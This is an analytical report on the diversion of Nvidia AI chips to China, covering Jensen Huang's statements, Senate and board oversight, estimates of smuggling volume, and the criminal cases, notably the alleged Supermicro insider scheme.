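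In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers. Nvidia responded, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. authorities allegedly placed secret tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. Nvidia had a commercial reason to be emphatic, because Chinese regulators had recently questioned it about possible back doors in its chips. The statement does not address whether Nvidia could locate a chip with the owner's agreement.

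### The same denial, after the arrests began

On 20 November 2025, Huang repeated his claim that there was no diversion. The same day, the Justice Department announced the arrest of American and Chinese nationals whom it accused of exporting Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Huang may have spoken before the announcement, but Kessler had said five months earlier that smuggling was happening, and Nvidia itself had explained in July why smuggled products were a poor buy. This makes the November denial harder to excuse than the one in May.

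On 8 December the Justice Department announced a case over exports and attempted exports of $160 million of H100s and H200s, and charges against three people linked to Supermicro followed in March 2026. Days after those charges, Senators Warren and Banks asked the commerce secretary to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials into granting Nvidia licences for China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). Huang made the remarks in an interview with Bloomberg, not in a licence application, so the senators' suspicion would matter most legally if Nvidia had made the same claim directly to the Commerce Department or had left information about diversion out of its dealings with the department.

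On 1 June 2026, Warren wrote to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and to Brooke Seawell, who chaired the board's audit committee. In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, she asked whether the audit committee agreed that the diversion of Nvidia products worth billions of dollars was a material legal risk. She asked whether the committee had evaluated the company's compliance, customer checks and monitoring after the Supermicro indictment, and whether it had commissioned any independent evaluation, for instance from outside auditors. She also asked about the records behind executives' claims that there was "no evidence" of diversion.

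That fourth question is the most useful. If Nvidia's compliance staff had searched for diversion and found none, they would have some record of the search, and Huang's denials would look like honest mistakes. But "no evidence" may have meant only that nobody had looked. Warren set a deadline of 18 June for answers.

Some of Warren's other evidence is weaker. She objected that Supermicro still appeared in Nvidia's partner directory after the indictment. But prosecutors had charged three individuals, not the company, and dropping one of Nvidia's main server makers would also have hurt many lawful buyers. She also contrasted Huang's statement on 30 April 2026 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero" with a Culper Research report, which alleged that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026. Culper is a short seller, so it profits if Nvidia's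 share price falls. Its figure also includes sales through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, so it could be right even if Nvidia sold nothing directly in China.

That same month Huang turned down Warren's invitation to testify and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales* reported.

### New overseers in November 2026

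Nvidia's board set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee on 17 November 2026. *Nvidia adds board oversight of national security and export compliance* (Betz, 2026) places the move amid Huang's resignation, leadership turmoil at the company and tighter American restrictions. Huang had returned as chief executive by 3 December, when he testified.

The committee has three directors, Suzanne Nora Johnson (the chair), Stephen Neal and John Dabiri, and will meet at least once a quarter. Nvidia said it would retain independent experts in law, national security and trade compliance. The company's existing national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee, and to the chief executive on daily operations. In the same announcement, board chairman Harvey Jones said Nvidia had "both a responsibility and an opportunity" to lead the industry on national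 security. Jones did not define the responsibility, but his statement is quite different from saying that chips cannot be tracked once sold.

The direct reporting line is probably the most valuable part. A compliance officer who believes that a big customer is diverting servers can now go to directors who do not run sales, which matters because the chief executive may have reasons not to want to hear it. The board would also find it harder to say later that it had received no warning. The use of outside experts partly addresses what Warren asked about in June. But Nvidia did not promise to audit its resellers, trace past shipments or publish what the committee finds.

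Morales (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, reported on 1 December that Nvidia was also opening three posts that would report to the chief executive: a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president of global intelligence. In his testimony two days later, Huang described the compliance and intelligence posts as new, but said he was promoting Nvidia's existing chief security officer to report to him. The intelligence post is the most unusual for a chipmaker. Compliance staff ordinarily check the documents a customer supplies, and an intelligence team could look for information the customer has left out.

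### What Huang told the Senate

At the hearing, Huang gave up the claim that there was no evidence. He acknowledged the smuggling and told the senators that the "complicated and vast" supply chain had "sources of leakages". In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". This is a much more moderate denial of ability than "cannot track". He offered to share information with the government and described Fleet Intelligence, software that Nvidia had deployed to help detect smuggling.

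His denial of knowledge was also narrower than before. Huang wrote that it was his "belief" that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a "customer it believed was diverting" them to China or would do so. The words "belief" and "believed" limit the denial to Huang's own view of sales to customers Nvidia thought were diverting chips or would do so.

One is "customer". If Nvidia sold to an honest server maker that then sold to a smuggler, Huang's sentence would still be true, because the smuggler was never Nvidia's customer. His sentence would not cover most of the routes into China that begin with a server maker.

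The other is "believed". Knowledge under the EAR is broader than belief, because it also covers wilful blindness. Someone who sees several warning signs and decides not to follow them up may never form a belief. In its fiscal 2025 annual report, Nvidia cautioned investors that its "we believe" statements "should not be read to indicate that we have conducted an exhaustive inquiry". That is standard legal wording and does not govern what Huang says to the Senate, but it shows that a company can say it believes something without having investigated it fully.

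Huang came closest to denying a duty when Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to users linked to China's military. He replied that the users were hard to know because "obviously they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), though he also called this a real problem for Nvidia and for the world. But the rental companies may well be Nvidia's customers, and Nvidia can ask them whom they serve before it ships their next order.

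Huang also told Senator Katie Britt that Nvidia was still investigating firms linked to Megaspeed, a large customer based in Singapore, and that it had learned of some of Megaspeed's affiliates from recent news reports. He had also had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which he did not volunteer to Nvidia's board. That raises the question of whether Nvidia vetted Megaspeed as it would have vetted any other customer. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and had given the executive no confidential information.

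### How strong is Nvidia's defence?

Nvidia has a better defense than its most damaging statements suggest. It usually sells to established companies in lawful transactions, and smugglers work hard to make the later sales look lawful too. If prosecutors are right about Supermicro, the conspirators included a co-founder of one of the companies whose checks Nvidia relied on, which a supplier cannot easily protect itself against.

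The government did not know where the chips were either, even though it had subpoenas, customs data and intelligence agencies. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters in 2025 that "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting" for investigation once they had gone overseas. For most of this period, US law required no licence to export the chips to Malaysia or Thailand and gave Nvidia no general duty to track a chip after a lawful sale. It would be odd to blame a company for not running a tracking system that Congress and BIS had never required.

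Stricter checks also have a commercial cost. Nvidia warned in its fiscal 2025 report that some customers outside China were already designing American chips out of their products to avoid the burden of export rules. Huang told the senators that not every customer or country would accept Fleet Intelligence. A chipmaker that was alone in requiring it might lose sales to competitors.

On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Mollman and Feldman also report Nvidia's statement that Huang had made its compliance with export law clear. The official's remark is meaningful evidence about whether Nvidia committed a crime, weaker evidence about whether BIS could bring a civil case, for which the standard is lower, and almost no evidence about whether Nvidia could have noticed more than it did.

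Companies ought to revise their statements when the evidence changes. Huang's admission came after a series of criminal cases, and he told the Senate that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

This defence explains well why Nvidia might not have known about diversion, but it does much less to explain why Huang assured the public, twice in six months, that diversion was not happening. In May 2025 he could have said instead that Nvidia sold to server makers, could not see most of what happened afterwards, and was worried about the reports. That would have been consistent with everything he said in December 2026, and it would have told officials that they could not rely on Nvidia to notice diversion. Warren told the December hearing that Huang had "repeatedly lied". The public record does not prove that he knew his assurances were false, but it does show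 that the company had no good basis for his confidence.

Internal records might show what Nvidia knew. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents and correspondence on the subject, "no matter how tangential", according to Hendrix's transcript. Senator Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas of board members. The most useful documents would be any warnings that Nvidia's compliance staff received before 20 November 2025, and any assurances about diversion that the company gave to Commerce while seeking licences for China.

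## How many chips have been diverted

How much Nvidia ought to have noticed depends partly on how many chips were diverted. Researchers have estimated this from court papers, news reports, online adverts and customs records. The most detailed attempt is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. It estimates that smugglers had moved chips with the combined computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% probability that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

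Epoch counts in H100 equivalents because smugglers deal in several models of chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. An A100, the model before the H100, counts as just under a third of an H100. A B200, from the later Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5. Epoch's central estimate is about 466,000 actual chips.

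### The reported cases

Epoch collected a dozen cases from 2024 and 2025 in which chips were allegedly diverted from the legal supply chain to China, excluding attempts it knew had failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Most of the allegations have not been proved in court.

Two cases account for more than four-fifths of the chips. The alleged Supermicro scheme involves about 80,000. Another 50,000 belong to Megaspeed, the Singapore-based customer that Huang discussed at the Senate hearing. Nvidia could not find these chips when it audited Megaspeed in late 2025. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). If none of the Megaspeed chips went to China, the total on Epoch's list falls to about 171,000 H100 equivalents.

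Epoch also gathered evidence of resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers have less reason to hide. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors advertising online and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One dealer told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

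The same chip can appear in both sets of evidence, once when it leaves the supply chain and again when a dealer sells it. Five of Epoch's twelve cases are in both sets. Some of the servers that the *Financial Times* found on sale in China in 2025 may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme, but Epoch could not tell how many. Epoch therefore estimated the total separately from each set and blended the two estimates, rather than adding the sets together.

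### From the cases to a total

A simplified version of Epoch's estimate puts total diversion at about 191,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro servers reached China, as did between none and all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips. The midpoints of these ranges are about 106,000 and 55,000 H100 equivalents, and the ten smaller cases add about 30,000.

Epoch then assumes that the reporting is about 80% accurate, which reduces the figure to 153,000. Finally, it assumes that journalists and investigators have found about a quarter of all the smuggling. Dividing 153,000 by 0.25 gives roughly 610,000. Epoch's own simulation, which draws random values for each assumption instead of using midpoints, produces a median of 530,000.

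Changing one assumption at a time, within Epoch's ranges, has these effects:

| Assumption | Range | Resulting total (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers that reached China | 50% to 100% | 500,000 to 720,000 |
| Megaspeed chips that reached China | 0% to 100% | 440,000 to 790,000 |
| Accuracy of the reporting | 61% to 94% | 470,000 to 720,000 |
| Share of smuggling detected | 80% to 10% | 190,000 to 1.5 million |

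The detection rate affects the estimate far more than any other input, and it has the least evidence behind it. Epoch based its 25% figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It reasoned that catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments, which makes chip smuggling easier to detect than many other illicit trades. That is sensible, but nothing known about AI chips is enough to determine the rate. Epoch also gives two different figures for the top of its range, 80% in the main text and 60% in a footnote.

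A 25% rate means that three smuggled chips went unnoticed for every one in the public record. If the hidden schemes had the same mix of sizes as the known ones, six of them would be as large as the two biggest known schemes. That seems like a lot to hide, though more evidence of smuggling has come out since Epoch published. Grunewald cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. The report relies on two people who know her, and it is unclear how many of those chips Megaspeed bought.

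If the report is right and the overlap with Epoch's cases is small, the known cases now involve nearly 400,000 chips, compared with Epoch's estimate of 466,000 for all smuggling through 2025. In that case, either the total is larger than Epoch estimated, or far more than a quarter of the smuggling is now known.

### Counting the sellers in China

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), an earlier report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its main method multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold.

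Reporters had found about 70 sellers. The estimate uses assumed ranges of 38 to 150 for the true number of sellers and 17 to 1,000 for the chips each sold per month. Values from the middle of those ranges, such as 75 sellers with 1,600 chips a year each, give a total of 120,000 chips a year.

The news reports Grunewald and Fist collected suggested an average of only about 200 chips per seller per year, which would make the total 15,000. Their estimate was higher because some reports described single deals for 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and because they thought the press might have missed larger and more professional smugglers. Most of their estimate therefore depends on a few big sellers whose volumes nobody has observed. They also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but they warned that some listings were probably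 fake.

Epoch's resale-based estimate is about 700,000 H100 equivalents. It uses the CNAS ranges, widened for 2025, and adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. Epoch gave more weight to its diversion-based estimate of 530,000, but the combined estimate was still 660,000 because averaging random draws from two skewed distributions raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range, which would be fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates were independent, and both estimates use some of the same journalism.

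ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated a lower total of 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, starting from the CNAS figure for 2024. The three estimates are fairly close, but they share so many inputs that their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

### Sales documents and customs records

The *Financial Times* found that at least $1 billion of chips were smuggled in the roughly three months after Washington restricted the H20, a finding Nvidia responded to in July 2025. This figure required less extrapolation. According to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*, the newspaper relied on documents and people familiar with the deals, and found that a company in Anhui province and its affiliates had sold nearly $400 million of B200 racks since mid-May. At $489,000 each, that is about 800 racks in little more than two months.

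Epoch converts the full $1 billion into about 24,000 chips. Four quarters at that pace would total 96,000 chips, roughly a third of Epoch's estimate of 280,000 for 2025. The two figures are compatible because the newspaper's is a minimum, but no reporter has documented most of the sales in Epoch's estimate.

Customs records provide a check that does not depend on informants. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have a stronger reason to mislabel goods leaving Malaysia than goods entering China. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers that arrived in Malaysia from one Asian country, bound for another, falsely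 declared as electric components.

The $3.2 billion gap would pay for roughly 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by Epoch's figures for the Supermicro case. Some of the gap may not reflect diversion, because countries often classify and value the same goods differently. These chips also can't be added to Epoch's total, because it may already include many of them.

### A small share of Nvidia's output

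Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) equates 1 million H100 equivalents with about 5% of the world's cumulative AI computing power, so the total is about 20 million, including chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. Grunewald and Fist cite estimates that Nvidia has 80% to 95% of the market. At 80%, its chips would amount to 16 million H100 equivalents, and the smuggled 660,000 would be about 4% of them. Epoch's full range for smuggled chips gives 2% to 10%. If Nvidia's share of the world's computing power is only 60%, which is possible because Google and Amazon now design so many of their own chips, the 4% rises to 5.5%.

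The same 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. China has around 10% of the world total, including the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Diversion can therefore add a lot to China's computing power while barely affecting Nvidia's sales.

The share may have fallen since then. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of newly sold chips has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If smugglers moved only as much computing power in 2026 as in 2025, their share of the total would have fallen by more than half.

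Culper Research, a short seller, claimed in May 2026 that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue, which seems hard to reconcile with 4%. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's summary, *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp*, the evidence includes trade records and company filings, which others can check, and a former Nvidia employee's unverifiable guess of "20% to 40%". Maher's *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA* reports that Gil Luria of DA Davidson, an analyst with no declared short position, suggested in mid-2025 that as much as 40% of revenue ultimately reflected Chinese demand.

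Chinese demand is much broader than smuggling, however, because it also includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Culper's and Epoch's figures could both be roughly right if rentals explain most of the difference, but Culper does not separate rented chips from smuggled ones.

Epoch does not count rented chips, and the evidence on them is poor. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that the computing power available to rent worldwide equals about 9 million H100s. This is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could be renting, and probably far above the real amount. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If that is right, and smuggled chips provide a third of the computing power inside China, as Epoch estimates, then Chinese companies rent about as much computing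 power as they get from smuggled chips.

The totals also cover only China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia.

### A few large orders or thousands of small ones

For a seller that has to vet its customers, the size of the orders may matter more than the total. Epoch's twelve cases are very uneven:

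| Chips in the case | Number of cases | Approximate chips | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 2 | 130,000 | 82% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 7 | 28,000 | 18% |
| Fewer than 1,000 | 3 | 500 | Under 1% |

Smuggling Epoch's figure of 466,000 chips over two years would have taken about 230 orders of 2,000 chips each, few enough for Nvidia or a server maker to send someone to visit every buyer. If smugglers had bought one eight-chip server at a time, they would have needed about 58,000 orders, too many for anyone to investigate each one properly.

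Large cases are probably overrepresented in the table, since prosecutors and reporters have more reason to pursue them. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records and found a much smaller trade. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, averaging about $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server. It considers its counts almost certainly too low.

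Small sales in China can begin with a large order abroad. A dealer who sells 200 chips at a time may be splitting up a purchase of 2,000, and Epoch could not establish how much of the dealers' stock came from large operations. Gregory Allen told the House science committee that The Information had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, the price in one reported deal, $100 million buys 2,000 chips. Even if thousands of Chinese customers received the chips, far fewer purchases may have supplied them.

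Large orders are easier to vet, but vetting does not always work. That $50,000 price comes from a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, according to the reporting that Epoch cites. Grunewald and Fist recount that the broker prepared for inspectors by helping the Chinese buyer set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and by renting data-centre space, where the chips sat for some weeks before they went to China.

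Smugglers can also change the size of their orders. Grunewald and Fist note that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes days at most to set up. If Nvidia inspected only orders above 1,000 chips, a smuggler could order 900 chips through each of several shell companies.

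## What the criminal cases show about where chips leave the legal chain

By 8 December 2026, American prosecutors had brought at least six criminal cases over Nvidia chips allegedly bound for China, and prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan had brought one each. Court papers can show who placed an order, what the buyer told the seller and whose checks failed, so they are better evidence of where chips leave the legal chain than any estimate of the total number diverted. Nvidia is not a defendant in any of the eight cases, and no prosecutor has publicly accused it of taking part in the alleged diversion.

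### Resellers accused of smuggling

In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people, Geng and Yang, in connection with a reseller called ALX Solutions. According to *2 Charged with $10s of Millions Worth of Nvidia Chips to China*, ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Supermicro in 2023 and 2024 and declared that its customers were in Singapore and Japan. One invoice for about $28.5 million named a buyer in Singapore, but an American export control officer there could not confirm that the chips had arrived, and the buyer did not exist at the address given. That sum would normally buy around 900 H100s, so either the invoice covered other equipment or ALX bought far more than 200.

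Prosecutors in Florida charged four people, Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen, in November 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that they bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that Ho and Li owned, and exported them to China through Malaysia and Thailand from September 2023. Janford had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that the group allegedly found customers in China before placing orders through Janford and a second American company. Prosecutors counted four shipments, two of which took a total of 400 A100s to China. Law enforcement stopped the other two. Corvex, an AI cloud company that Raymond had been about to join, said it had no part in the scheme and withdrew his job offer.

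The U.S. Department of Justice announced the next case in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty to smuggling that October. The department says Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. CyberScoop reported that Hao Global sold the full $160 million worth to Chinese businesses, but the department's figure includes attempted exports, so fewer chips may have arrived.

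The computer maker Lenovo sold the chips. Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000, according to The Wire China, which found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Lenovo told the publication that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances.

Prosecutors charged two other businessmen in the same investigation, Fanyue Gong of New York and Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT services company in Virginia. Both allegedly conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). Prosecutors in Houston also allege that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a made-up brand. Relabeling disguises the goods themselves, so an exporter who does it no longer relies on a false customer.

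In the largest and most recent reseller case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in California, on 1 October 2026. He allegedly smuggled servers worth more than $300 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with documents that named permissible end users and destinations.

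In one transaction Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. That is an ordinary price for an eight-chip machine, so it would not have alarmed a supplier by itself. But between January and October 2024, EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies, which would normally have no reason to pay for servers.

### An attempt that failed, and two cases abroad

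In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to send chips to China through Thailand. According to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026), a reprint of the government's announcement, they sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company. The buyers in Thailand were allegedly fictitious.

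Nvidia told The Daily Signal that the complaint "shows that our due diligence process works well", because the three had tried several times to pass its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us". This is the best public evidence that Nvidia's screening can stop a smuggler, but it is Nvidia's own account, and "from us" leaves open whether the group obtained chips from anyone else.

Singapore's case is the oldest of the eight. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with defrauding server suppliers by misrepresenting who would use the servers. The case involves about $390 million of servers, and Singapore's government said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied machines that then went to Malaysia. The fraud charge doesn't depend on American export law, and prosecutors can prove it without showing that any server reached China.

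Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026. According to EconoTimes, 74 of 130 servers containing B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, allegedly entered China. At eight chips a server, that would be about 590 chips.

EconoTimes' overview of five American cases, published on 1 December, mentions guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, without identifying which case each belongs to. Some of the older cases below may therefore have progressed since the date given.

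| Case | Amount | Route | Seller | Sham buyer or end user | Allegedly complicit | Allegedly deceived | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $390 million | Singapore, Malaysia | Dell, Supermicro | Buyers in Singapore | Three men | The suppliers | Charged, February 2025 |
| ALX Solutions | Over 200 H100s | Declared for Singapore and Japan | Supermicro | A company missing from its address | Geng, Yang | Supermicro | Charged, August 2025 |
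| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s, plus two stopped shipments | Malaysia, Thailand | Not public | Janford | Ho, Raymond, Li, Chen | US authorities; suppliers' role unclear | Charged, November 2025 |
| Hao Global | $160 million, including attempts | From US warehouses | Lenovo | Hao Global | Hsu (admitted), Gong, Yuan | Lenovo | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty, October 2025; Gong and Yuan charged |
| Supermicro insiders | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | US, Taiwan, Southeast Asia | Supermicro | A Southeast Asian company | Liaw, Chang, Shao, Sun (admitted) | Supermicro's compliance staff, US inspectors | Sun pleaded guilty, October 2026; Liaw awaits trial; Chang and Shao at large |
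| Zheng, Kelly and English | Millions of dollars sought | Thailand (planned) | A Californian hardware company | Invented Thai buyers | All three | Attempt on Nvidia, by its account | Charged, March 2026 |
| EarthMade | Over $300 million | Malaysia, Singapore | Not public | False end users | Lui and others | US authorities; suppliers' role unclear | Arrested, October 2026 |

The dollar figures in these cases total about $3.4 billion. Most of the American cases involve a crooked reseller, but roughly three-quarters of the total comes from the Supermicro case, in which prosecutors say people inside the server maker ran the scheme.

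### The Supermicro case, step by step

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro in 1993 and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The account below comes mainly from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. It consists of allegations, except for what Sun has admitted.

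The scheme began with a pass-through company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and they directed Company-1's executives to order servers as if the company would use them itself. Between 2024 and 2025, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro.

Supermicro would approve the orders only if it believed that Company-1 was the end user, so the defendants and Company-1's executives then prepared false records to that effect. This step sets the case apart from the others because a senior vice president at the server maker could find out what its compliance staff would ask, while a reseller would have to guess.

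Many of the servers then went from an American plant to Supermicro's own facilities in Taiwan, and from there to Company-1. Neither leg would normally have needed a licence at the time if the stated end user had been genuine. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China.

Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers took this route between late April and mid-May 2025. The hurry may be explained by a Biden-era licensing rule that was due to take effect on 15 May. The department gives a diverted amount for only this part of the $2.5 billion and describes the rest as "massive quantities".

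The final step was to satisfy Supermicro's compliance team, which audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. The defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. EconoTimes reports that the team recorded 2,107 servers. With eight chips in each, that would be about 17,000 chips, or roughly a fifth of the 80,000 that Epoch AI attributes to the scheme. If both figures are right, most of the purchases would have been unaccounted for even if every recorded server had been real, unless the auditors had asked to see only some of the purchases.

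Some of the replicas were still in use in December 2025, when the Commerce Department came to inspect. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared them beforehand, and surveillance cameras recorded the work. According to EconoTimes, Sun answered the officials' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. The Justice Department describes the display as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not claim it succeeded.

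### How far the evidence goes

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is a conviction and makes the account of the staged inspection hard to dispute, but it does not establish what Liaw knew. Sun has agreed to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, so a jury may hear from the person who allegedly took Liaw's instructions. A judge is due to sentence Sun in September 2027.

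Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, as a defendant. In *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice connects the scheme for the first time to Megaspeed, Nvidia's customer in Singapore. Shao allegedly paid for servers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the servers were for. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems and that Shao is a fugitive.

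In one of the new allegations, a compliance check worked at first. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), drawing on the Justice Department and the Associated Press, reports that the server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, about four months before Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the server maker's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

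If that is true, Supermicro's compliance staff had correctly identified and blocked the customer, and a board member bypassed them. The staff could have caught the second order only by asking why a Japanese company suddenly needed so many machines, or by hearing from someone else that the company was a front.

Oreskovic (2026) writes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that the charges "do not accuse Nvidia or its CEO, Huang, of direct involvement". He also notes Huang's testimony that leaks probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". That exactly describes the original scheme, in which Supermicro was Nvidia's customer, Company-1 was Supermicro's, and the Chinese buyers were Company-1's.

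### Supermicro's response and its exposure

Supermicro is not a defendant either, as the company stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). It described Chang as a sales manager, though prosecutors call him a general manager. It also said that it was cooperating with the government and that the alleged conduct broke its policies. The company ended Sun's contract and cut ties with the other two, and its board began an investigation and has published an update on it, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

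Supermicro has a good argument, because the prosecutors themselves say the defendants set out to deceive its compliance staff. In their account, the staff asked for proof of the end user, blocked a suspicious customer and went to count the stock. But Fortune (2026) pointed out that Supermicro had broken export rules before, in a case concerning Iran, so it had more reason than most companies to design controls that a senior salesman could not bypass.

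Supermicro could still be liable even though it has not been charged. Under US law, a company can be criminally liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, and these sales brought in revenue. BIS could also bring a strict-liability case if it treated Supermicro as the exporter, and the maximum fine on the $510 million of servers alone would be about $1 billion.

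Nvidia is in a far safer position because it sold components to an established American manufacturer, and nothing in the public charges suggests that anyone at Nvidia saw the false records or knew about the replicas.

### Where a check could have worked

The eight prosecutions are a skewed sample of smuggling. American prosecutors can most easily charge people who live in the United States or who bought from American companies, and investigators find schemes that leave invoices, text messages or camera footage. A data-centre company in Malaysia that quietly resold last year's servers would be much less likely to be prosecuted. Most of the detail in these cases is also unproved.

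With those reservations, the cases can be sorted by where someone stopped the diversion or might have:

| Point in the chain | Cases in which a check there worked or might have |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Zheng, Kelly and English, by Nvidia's account; Supermicro, because of the size of the orders |
| Server maker | ALX; Hao Global; Singapore; Supermicro, if insiders had not been supplying the answers |
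| Reseller | None of the American cases |
| Customs | Janford and EarthMade; the last leg of the Supermicro route |
| After delivery | ALX, where an officer went looking for the buyer; Supermicro |

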